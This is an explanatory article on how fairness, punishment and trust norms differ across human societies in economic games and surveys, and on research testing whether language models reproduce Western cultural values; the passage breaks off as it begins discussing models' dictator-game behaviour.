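# Which culture's cooperation norms language models reproduce

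## How do fairness, punishment and trust differ between societies?

Cooperation norms are a society's shared expectations about sharing, contributing, trusting and punishing, and they vary considerably between societies. Villagers in one place accept an uneven split of money that people elsewhere reject at a cost to themselves, and in some cities people punish the generous members of a group about as harshly as the stingy ones. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now advise and act for people in many of these societies, which raises the question of whose norms the models reproduce.

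A language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, its developers adjust the program's internal numbers to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. In preference tuning, they train it further toward responses that human or automated raters prefer. Either stage can favour one society's habits, because neither the people who write most of the web nor the people who rate answers are representative of humanity. Researchers test for this bias by giving models the same value surveys and economic games that human populations have already taken, so the quality of the human data limits the comparison.

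### Four games

Much of the human evidence comes from short games that anonymous players play for real money. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps everything, so any gift shows some concern for the other person or for what is fair.

The ultimatum game adds a veto to the dictator game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. If the proposer offers $10 out of $100, a responder who cares only about money accepts, because the alternative is zero. A proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004), the opening analysis of a project in fifteen societies, reports that most players in every experiment up to that time had departed from this prediction. Rejecting the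 offer is a costly punishment, because the responder gives up $10 to deprive the proposer of $90. Running both games with the same population helps to separate motives, since people who offer a lot in the ultimatum game but little in the dictator game were probably afraid of rejection.

In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender gives $10 and the experimenter triples it, the receiver has $30. Both players gain if the receiver returns $15, but the sender loses $10 if the receiver returns nothing. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness, as Lin and Gelfand explain in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*

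The public goods game puts a whole group in this position. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) ran the game around the world with groups of four. Each player receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to contribute to a common project. Every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each player, including the contributor, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor ends up 0.6 tokens worse off.

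If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the project holds 60 tokens and returns 24 to each player. The contributors end with 24, and the free rider, who also kept 20, ends with 44.

Punishment can cancel the gain from free riding. Once the contributions are visible, any player may pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. The free rider earned 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. If the three contributors together spend 4 tokens on punishment, the free rider loses those 12 tokens but still has more than the contributors, who now hold 22 or 23 each. Because punishing uses up the punisher's own tokens, each contributor would prefer that the other two do it. Players may also punish anyone,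 including contributors. A free rider who spends 3 tokens on punishing a contributor cuts that person from 24 to 15. Punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more is known as antisocial punishment.

### What counts as a fair offer

The ultimatum game had seemed to produce similar results everywhere until a 1996 experiment with the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta had all played it in much the same way. Students typically offer between 42 and 48 percent on average, and their most common offer is half. The Machiguenga offered 26 percent on average, and their responders rejected only one offer.

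To test whether the Machiguenga were an exception, twelve field researchers, most of them anthropologists, ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. The players were foragers, herders and small farmers, and in most places the stakes were worth at least a day's wages. Henrich and colleagues report mean offers from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Student offers fall in the upper part of that range.

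Responders differed even more than proposers. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although 47 percent of those offers gave them 30 percent of the money or less. The Quichua also accepted every offer, although the offers they received were even worse. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24 percent of all offers and 43 percent of offers that gave them 20 percent of the money or less. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many proposers offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues see a parallel with village life there, where people compete for status by giving gifts.

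Other groups seem to have brought their daily habits into the game. When the Orma, herders in Kenya, played a public goods game, they recognised it at once as a *harambee*, the collection that households make for a new road or school. They called it "the harambee game" and gave 58 percent on average.

Ultimatum offers were higher in societies whose economies reward cooperation beyond the family and in those with more market integration, which the team combined with settlement size and political complexity in a single index. People who hunt whales from boats gain a great deal from such cooperation, while households that garden alone gain very little. Together, the two measures account for 47 percent of the variation in mean offers between groups. The evidence that markets teach people to deal fairly with strangers is weaker than that figure suggests, because there are only fifteen societies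 and the researchers ranked them on several of these features by standing in line and swapping places until everyone agreed. Within societies, wage work, schooling and wealth rarely predicted what a person offered, and Tsimane villagers near the market town played no differently from those farther away.

Group membership did predict behaviour, and the group was sometimes very local. The Achuar and the Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, live together and often intermarry. The experimenters paired them at random, so both faced the same risk of rejection. Achuar proposers offered 43 percent and Quichua proposers 25 percent. A norm can belong to a community much smaller than a country, so when researchers ask a model to answer "as a person from Ecuador", they may be grouping together communities with different norms.

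### Who gets punished

The first round of fieldwork gave little evidence about punishment in places where hardly anyone made a low offer. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) had responders state in advance which offers they would refuse, from zero to the whole sum. The sample was 1,762 adults in fifteen populations, including students and other adults in the United States.

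In every population, people refused more often as the offer fell from half toward nothing, but refusal rates varied widely between populations. Overall, 56.5 percent of people would turn down an offer of 10 percent. Fewer than 15 percent would do so in five societies, including the Samburu of Kenya and the Tsimane, while more than 60 percent would in four others.

The team also tested whether people punish on behalf of others. A third player, who starts with half the sum the dictator has to divide, watches the division and may pay a fifth of their own money to have the dictator fined. If the dictator gives away $10 of $100, for example, the onlooker can pay $10 of their $50 to have the dictator fined $30. When the dictator gave nothing, about 28 percent of Tsimane and Hadza onlookers were willing to pay, compared with more than 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples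 in Kenya.

Populations that punished more also tended to give more in the dictator game, which fits, though only loosely, the theory that punishment sustains norms of sharing. For *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the dictator, ultimatum and third-party games in two villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, and with American undergraduates. The villagers punished much less than the students, and most would accept an offer of zero. We therefore can't infer what a population considers a fair share from how readily it punishes, and the same caution applies to a model.

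Some people again refused overgenerous offers, this time in six of the fourteen non-student populations. Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is an unlikely explanation, since players had to answer test questions correctly before they could play.

All of these games last one round, so they cannot show how punishment affects a group over time. To study this, Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities play the public goods game described above. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. Because all the participants were students, they were roughly similar in age and class, so differences between cities were less likely to reflect differences in who took part.

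Cities differed only slightly in how severely players punished free riders, but they differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which is punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Players in Boston and Melbourne did little of this, while players in Muscat and Athens, at the other extreme, spent heavily on it. The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

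| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
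| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment raised cooperation. In this experiment, it did so in eleven of the sixteen cities, and the other five showed no statistically significant change. Students in Muscat contributed more than students in Boston when punishment wasn't possible, but little more than half as much when it was. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

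Revenge is the most likely motive for paying to punish a contributor, which is known as antisocial punishment. Low contributors who have just lost tokens can guess who punished them, and in seven cities antisocial punishment rose sharply among players who had been punished in the previous round. Herrmann and colleagues also found that it was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where citizens are more ready to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They also suggest that people in societies built on close-knit networks may see an anonymous partner as an outsider and resent being fined by one.

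These are correlations across sixteen groups of students, and the groups don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western. Herbert Gintis, in a commentary on the experiment, tied low antisocial punishment to democracy, but China "strongly bucks the trend", according to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*. In the table, Chengdu is among the Swiss cities, and Athens, the capital of an EU democracy, is next to Muscat.

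### What people tell interviewers

Games are expensive and most of them reach only students or a few villages, while surveys can cover whole countries. The World Values Survey, the source of the figures on tax evasion and fare dodging, repeatedly measures values and beliefs in representative national samples. Since 1981 it has also included a question on whether "most people can be trusted" or one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Lin and Gelfand call this question the de facto standard for comparing trust between nations.

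The Global Preference Survey is more closely connected to the games. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2017), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, home to about 90 percent of the world's population, as part of a 2012 Gallup poll. They measured risk taking, patience, altruism, trust, and positive and negative reciprocity. To choose the questions, they had 409 German undergraduates play games for real money and answer a long list of candidate items, then kept the items that best predicted play. For trust, people rate from 0 to 10 how well this sentence describes them: "I assume that people have only the best intentions" (Falk and colleagues, appendix). Altruism combines a general question about giving to good causes with a hypothetical one about how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros the person would donate. Negative reciprocity, the willingness to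 punish unfair treatment at a cost to oneself, is measured with three items, which cover taking revenge, punishing someone who is unfair to you, and punishing someone who is unfair to others.

National averages differ on all six measures. Sub-Saharan Africa is a third of a standard deviation below the world mean on trust, for example. But people in the same country differ far more from each other than national averages do. Falk and colleagues calculate that nationality accounts for 7 percent of the variation between individuals in negative reciprocity, 8 percent in trust and 12 percent in altruism, so a person's country is a weak predictor of whether they will punish a cheat.

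Careless or unstable answers might inflate these differences within countries, because errors average out in national figures but remain in individual scores. For risk taking, the researchers calculated that error would have to make up more than four fifths of the measured variation before differences between countries matched those within them. That is about twice the share that repeated tests suggest. But the share of variation that lies between populations depends on which populations are compared. In the field experiments of 2006, differences between populations accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the lowest ultimatum offer people would accept. The sample ranged from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Accra, and participants made decisions about real money.

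Trust measured in surveys is harder to reconcile with trust measured in games. Even the two survey questions have national averages that correlate at only 0.49 across 60 countries. Lin and Gelfand found that answers to the World Values Survey question correlate at 0.70 with the quality of a country's institutions and at 0.68 with individualism. For the amounts people send in trust games, across 35 countries, both correlations are 0.29 and neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

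One reason is that the survey question leaves "most people" undefined. Respondents may think of neighbours and colleagues or of strangers in a distant city, and which group they think of may differ between countries. In the game, the partner is always an anonymous stranger. A person may also send money in the game out of generosity or a taste for risk while expecting little back. The surveys use representative national samples, while the games often use students. The German validation test showed that the Global Preference Survey item predicts play among students in one country, but this does not establish that national averages on the item will rank countries as the game does.

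Lin and Gelfand go further and argue that both kinds of measure are biased toward the West. They write that people in many societies rely on close and committed relationships rather than on assuming that others mean well, and that a test about anonymous strangers makes such people look distrustful. The argument is plausible, but the correlations cannot establish it. If good courts and honest officials make strangers safer to deal with, people in countries that have them should trust strangers more, and even an unbiased measure would show the same pattern. Lin and Gelfand themselves cite an experiment in which exposure to well-functioning institutions raised trust. Their average correlation between trust and cultural similarity to the United States is also small, at 0.16.

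### Where WEIRD populations stand out

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) described the people psychologists study most as WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96 percent of participants came from Western industrialised countries with 12 percent of the world's population. They also reviewed research on topics from visual illusions to fairness, and concluded that WEIRD people are frequent outliers and a poor basis for claims about humans in general.

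The evidence on cooperation is more mixed than the acronym WEIRD suggests. Western students reject low ultimatum offers more often than people in most small-scale societies, and in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham they rarely punish high contributors. But they look less generous in the dictator game, where their most common gift is nothing, whereas few or no people among the Orma, the Hadza and the Tsimane gave nothing. Youth may explain part of this difference, since behaviour in these games keeps changing until people reach their mid-twenties. If so, students are a doubtful guide even to how other adults in their own countries behave.

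In the experiment of Herrmann and colleagues, Western groups stood out only when punishment was possible. Without it, Copenhagen contributed the most of all sixteen cities and Melbourne the least. In the survey averages, Western Europe is half a standard deviation above the world mean on patience, but within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean on altruism, trust and both kinds of reciprocity. The United States, Canada and Australia score higher on trust than Western Europe, and the same as the Middle East and North Africa.

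Some tests will therefore be much better than others at showing which human populations a language model resembles. A model that offers half in the ultimatum game plays like a student in Pittsburgh, but half was also the most common offer among the Orma and among the Shona of Zimbabwe. How the model answers the question about "most people", or how it treats a player who contributed more than it did, would rule out many more populations.

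## Do models answer value surveys like people in rich Western democracies?

When researchers give language models the World Values Survey, the answers usually resemble those of people in rich Western democracies more than those of people elsewhere. Chinese and American models both show this tendency, and tests from 2026 still find it. But the resemblance is rough, many answers change when researchers reword the prompt, and few of the questions concern fairness, punishment or trust. Most of the tests examine a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt names no country, culture or character.

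### GPT as one more country

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues treated GPT, from the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT, as if it were another country in the survey. The human data came from 94,278 people in 65 nations, surveyed between mid-2017 and early 2022. A model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. The researchers therefore asked GPT each question 1,000 times, which also gave them about as many answers as a national sample. After data cleaning, 262 variables remained.

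They put these variables on a common scale and grouped populations with similar answers. The populations closest to GPT were the United States and Uruguay, followed by Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

The study's best-known figure is a correlation of −0.70 between a nation's cultural distance from the United States and its similarity to GPT, so more distant nations tended to resemble GPT less. Atari and colleagues measured similarity by correlating each nation's average answers with GPT's across all the variables. A nation scored high if its people gave high ratings to much the same questions as GPT did. They took cultural distance from an existing index, which covered 49 of the nations. Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about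 half of the variation between nations in their similarity to GPT. The result held when the researchers used ranks instead of raw scores, and when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries.

The correlation does not measure how closely GPT resembles Americans. It could be the same whether similarity scores fell from 0.9 in the United States to 0.7 in the most distant country or from 0.3 to 0.1. It also isn't independent evidence beyond the grouping of countries, because anyone who answers somewhat like an American will tend to differ from people whose culture is far from America's. Cultural distance may also be a proxy for wealth, since the similarity scores correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with national income per person and with the United Nations' index of human development.

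Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was unlike every population in some respects. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many questions into a few dimensions, starting with those that capture the most variation. GPT was near the Western countries on the first two dimensions but was an outlier on the third and fourth. So although GPT was closer to the United States than to any other country, it was not especially close.

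The lean extended beyond opinions to how GPT groups words. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in Western countries tend to pair hair with beard, which is in the same category, while people in many other places pair it with shampoo, which is used on it. On twenty such triads, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model toward either answer, so deliberate tuning of its opinions probably doesn't fully explain the lean.

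*Which Humans?* offers less evidence about trust. Atari and colleagues repeated their map of countries for six groups of questions, including one on trust, and report a similar pattern each time. GPT was particularly close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes, but they don't report this for trust.

The GPT of 2023 is out of date, but Atari says that the team has since repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed (MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*).

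### Rich or Western?

The acronym WEIRD combines five traits that often occur together. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) scored 64 countries and territories on each trait separately, then compared each population's answers to 47 questions about social values with those of GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model. Higher scores on each of the five traits were associated with a closer match. In a regression that included all five, only two still predicted the match: national income per person, which was the strongest predictor, and being Western, which was only just statistically significant. The model also matched Russia and several East Asian populations fairly well.

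The populations this model represented worst were poor, and they are also the ones psychologists are least likely to sample. Comparing Americans with Japanese or Koreans, who are also rich, could therefore miss much of the skew.

"American" is also too narrow a label. A study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab found that leading models tend to be closer to Canadian than to American public opinion on a range of social and political questions (reported in McIntyre, July 2026, *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*).

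### Chinese models and newer models

Much of the later research places models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to score countries on two axes. One runs from survival values, centred on economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional values to secular ones. In 2024, Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five GPT models on the map alongside 107 countries and found that the models were near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

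Only one of the ten questions, whether most people can be trusted, is about cooperation. The others cover happiness, respect for authority, signing petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's goals and the qualities children should learn. A model's position on this map could therefore change a lot without any change in how it would share money or treat someone who cheats.

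*AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) recounts how The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models in June 2026 and plotted them on these axes. Most fell in the self-expression half. A model's country of origin was evidently a poor guide to its position. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were close together and farthest toward self-expression. GPT-4o was in almost the same place as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, while DeepSeek's later V4 Flash was at the opposite end of the traditional–secular axis from R1. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood apart on the traditional side.

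In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models' values differ by country of origin, using ten Chinese and ten American models. The American models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The researchers used 19 items from the World Values Survey, on which people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable actions such as divorce or terrorism are, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the models' answers with those of several thousand Chinese and American people.

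Haslett and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of ratings and 0 means no relation. On the World Values Survey items, the models' similarity to American respondents was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American models, and on the moral questionnaire there was no detectable difference between the two groups of models. The models answered in Chinese for the comparison with Chinese respondents, which favoured a match with them. The main World Values Survey result excludes five of the twenty models because they refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion.

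Haslett and colleagues then removed parts of each survey to see which produced the gap. On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from care, which Americans and models rated highly and Chinese respondents rated as average. Removing equality or proportionality did not narrow the gap, so the values closest to fairness do not explain why the models looked American. In the World Values Survey, the items that contributed most were homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to. Chinese respondents were more lenient than Americans about such claims, and the models were strict.

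The item on benefits is the most relevant to cooperation, since Herrmann and colleagues found harsher antisocial punishment where people readily excuse benefit fraud. But their students in Chengdu did little antisocial punishment, so even among humans, answers to this item don't reliably predict behaviour in a particular place.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) covered many more countries in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option on 144 questions from the survey, and compared these estimates with the real percentages in 66 countries and regions. A score of 1 means that the two sets of percentages are identical. On a question with four options, a model that moves a fifth of a country's people to the next option but is otherwise correct scores about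 0.93.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.89 for Chile and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar. It also scored surprisingly well for Mongolia and Slovakia, but rather poorly for China. A country's score depends partly on how close its own answers are to the world average, because any middling set of percentages will fit a country near that average. Liu and colleagues accounted for this by measuring how well the average of all the countries' answers fits each country. By that standard, DeepSeek-R1 fits the United States about as well as expected, some other developed countries better, and most countries worse, including Chile, Mongolia and Slovakia.

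Liu and colleagues also compared the models with each of the three latest rounds of the survey. On 75 questions that appear in all three, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the most recent round. But they included only countries that the models matched about as well as the world average did, so the finding may not apply to countries where the fit is poor.

### How much of the answer comes from the prompt?

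A person who thinks most people can be trusted will probably still think so if the interviewer reads the options in reverse order. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models are as consistent, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

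The options offered can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the eleven countries, but a ranking reappeared once they removed that option. A forced choice may still reveal some bias, but it is weak evidence that the model would act on the ranking when it doesn't have to.

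Khan and colleagues also examined whether a model whose answers match a culture's on one topic will match it on others. They used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which include individualism and uncertainty avoidance. For every subset of the six, they sorted countries into groups and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance, both for the models' answers and for human data. A model's resemblance to Americans on religion and sexuality therefore gives little reason to expect it to trust or punish as Americans do.

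Khan and colleagues last tested steerability, which is whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a named country. On average, the steered models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio was still 1.94 after an optimiser used real answers to improve the prompts. They conclude that people from any other country are a better proxy for a population than a model is.

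That conclusion is fair for replacing a national survey with a model, but the ratios make models look less human than they are. They compare models' individual answers with the averages of whole countries, and a single person is also far from a national average. If nationality accounts for 8 percent of the variation in trust, as Falk and colleagues estimate, a typical person is about 2.4 times as far from their own country's average as two countries' averages are from each other. A ratio of 1.94 would be unremarkable for a person, although 6.14 would be very high.

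Overall rankings of countries seem steadier than single answers. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options or changed the examples in their prompts, each model's country scores barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the old and new scores. They averaged over 144 questions, so errors on single questions could cancel out. They also asked for percentages, which can shift slightly, whereas a single choice can only stay the same or switch to another option.

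### The noise-to-signal ratio

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, proposed a way to check whether an answer is steady enough to interpret. They gave the ten questions of the cultural map to twelve models and measured three kinds of variation for each question:

- Seed variation is how much a model's answers differ when the prompt stays the same and only the random seed changes, the number that fixes the model's random choices.
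- Prompt variation is how much the answers differ across thirty wordings of the instructions. These combine ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person", with a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone.
- Between-model variation is how much the average answers of the twelve models differ from each other.

All three are standard deviations, and they combine as follows:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed variation + prompt variation) / between-model variation

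When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, is an example on the question of whether most people can be trusted. Its seed variation was 0.48, which on a question with two options means that three of its ten runs disagreed with the other seven. Its prompt variation was 0.45, or eight dissenting answers among the thirty wordings. The variation between models was 0.44, so the ratio is (0.48 + 0.45) / 0.44, or about 2.1. One answer from Phi3-Mini is therefore nearly useless for judging whether it gives the trusting answer more often than other models.

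GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer to the trust question in all ten runs but a different one under seven of the thirty wordings, for a ratio of 0.99. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, never changed its answer. Anthropic's interface does not let users set a seed, so the model's seed variation was zero by construction, but this does not explain its consistency across the thirty wordings.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that Nguyen and Ahmad could score. It exceeded 1 for five of the twelve models on the trust question. The table gives each model's position on the map under the neutral tone. Higher numbers mean more self-expression and more secular values.

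| Model | Made in | Self-expression | Secular values | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | not placed | not placed | 4 of 9 |
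| Llama3.1-8B | United States | not placed | not placed | 4 of 8 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

Changing only the tone of the instructions, to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is as far as GPT-4o is from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table. Nguyen and Ahmad note that shifts of this size are comparable to the distances between real countries. Qwen2.5-3B, however, moved by at most 0.11 units.

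The results still leaned Western. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was within 0.4 units of the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT. The other two models had no position because Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers, refused the question about pride in its nationality. Such refusals are a growing problem for this kind of research, because the topics that developers train models to avoid are often the ones that separate countries most clearly.

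The lean held up even though so many of the answers were noisy. This is possible because the ratio compares models with each other, not with countries. Suppose all twelve models answered that most people can be trusted, with only an occasional slip. Variation between models would be close to zero and the ratio could be very high, yet the models would clearly belong with the high-trust countries. The 49 high ratios are therefore evidence against claims that one model is more Western than another, but much weaker evidence against the claim that models as a group lean toward the West.

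The count of 49 also depends on adding the two kinds of noise. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o-mini on national pride, this lowers the ratio from 1.18 to about 0.86. Nine of the twelve models are also small enough to run on a personal computer, though GPT-4o, a large model, was noisier than most of them.

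All of these tests were in English. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the Western lean may come from how researchers have surveyed models, with ten questions in one language, at least as much as from the models' training. Haslett and colleagues found evidence against the strongest version of this idea: their models leaned toward Americans on two questionnaires and in Chinese as well as English.

### Do models have an answer pattern of their own?

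Qi and colleagues cite Boelaert and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that models have idiosyncratic response patterns that match no human group. On this view, calling a model Western is misleading, because its answers can be closer to those of Western respondents than to any other group's and still be far from them.

Several findings fit this view. GPT was an outlier on two of the main dimensions in *Which Humans?*, and the models in the table are scattered over a wide area. Models also tend to lack the disagreement found within any real population. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave the maximum of 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, under every wording that Nguyen and Ahmad tried, though no country's people are unanimous on this. Qi and colleagues chose an older model partly because newer ones such as GPT-4 often assigned nearly all the probability to one option.

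But in study after study, how closely models' answers match a country's has a great deal to do with that country's wealth and culture. If models had only patterns of their own, this relationship should be weak. Models can lean Western and also have patterns of their own. On questions such as homosexuality, they differ from the world average in the same direction as rich Western countries, but they go further than any Western population and their answers hardly vary. "Western" therefore describes the direction of the lean fairly well, but a model's answers are a poor substitute for a survey of Westerners.

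Liu and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that DeepSeek-R1's answers reflect an average across countries instead of any one country's view. The model scored almost equally well for each of the countries it matched best, although those countries differ somewhat from one another. Their method may encourage this result, because the model has to state percentages for people in general, and an average is a reasonable answer to that question.

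### From answers to behaviour

Survey answers are an uncertain guide to behaviour even in humans, as the mismatch between trust surveys and trust games shows. The gap may be wider for a model. A person who tells an interviewer that one must be very careful in dealing with people has dealt with them for years and may have lost money to some. A model answers without that experience and without facing any consequences for its answer.

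Models' answers also depend on the set-up when the questions are indirect. Khan and colleagues had models choose between two versions of a job applicant's cover letter, for instance one in an individualist tone and one in a collectivist tone. When the models had to explain their choice before making it, their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

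Another approach, which avoids the artificial setting of a questionnaire, is to study what models say in ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has identified more than 3,000 values in Claude's responses to real users and grouped those that tend to appear in the same responses, such as warmth and encouragement. But a model's warmth toward a user doesn't show whether it would divide money fairly between that user and a stranger.

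Evidence is lacking on whether a model's survey answers and its choices correlate as they do across human societies. Among people, condemning benefit fraud and not punishing high contributors may both result from living under institutions that work. A model may have learned to condemn fraud from text or from the people who rated its answers, without learning anything about how to treat generous group members.

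## Whose fairness and trust do models show in economic games?

By default, language models don't play like people from any one society. In tests published in 2026, models' average ultimatum offers ranged from 2 to 68 percent of the money, wider than the range of averages across the fifteen small-scale societies. Many models favour an even split, often more consistently than people do. Others offer almost nothing, and some switch between the two when researchers reword the task. Several papers report that a model plays like humans, but the comparison may be with visitors to a games festival in Barcelona or with an average pooled from many experiments.

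### A formula for fairness

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for how much people dislike unequal outcomes, and researchers now fit it to models as well:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

U is the value of an outcome to the player. The weight α measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other person, and the weight β measures how much the player dislikes having more. Both weights are zero for someone who cares only about money.

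In a dictator game over 100 units, each unit given away leaves the dictator with 1 less and narrows the gap between the players by 2, so giving is worthwhile when β is above 0.5. With β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40, giving 20 is worth 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44, and an even split is worth 50. With β = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 60 and an even split is still worth 50, so the dictator gives nothing.

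The other weight, α, explains rejections in the ultimatum game. Suppose it is 0.5. An offer of 30 leaves the responder 40 behind and is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, which is better than the zero from rejecting it. An offer of 20 is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so the responder rejects it, along with any other offer below 25.

Some human behaviour doesn't fit the formula. Under the formula, a dictator never gives more than half, since that costs money and leaves the dictator with less than the other player. Nobody with a β below 1 would refuse a generous offer either, yet responders among the Au and the Gnau often did.

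### Even splits in the dictator game

Most models researchers have tested behave as if β were above 0.5. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper dated December 2025, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in the role of dictator. In their version, the other player can refuse the gift, but the dictator then keeps the whole sum, so the dictator has no reason to fear a refusal.

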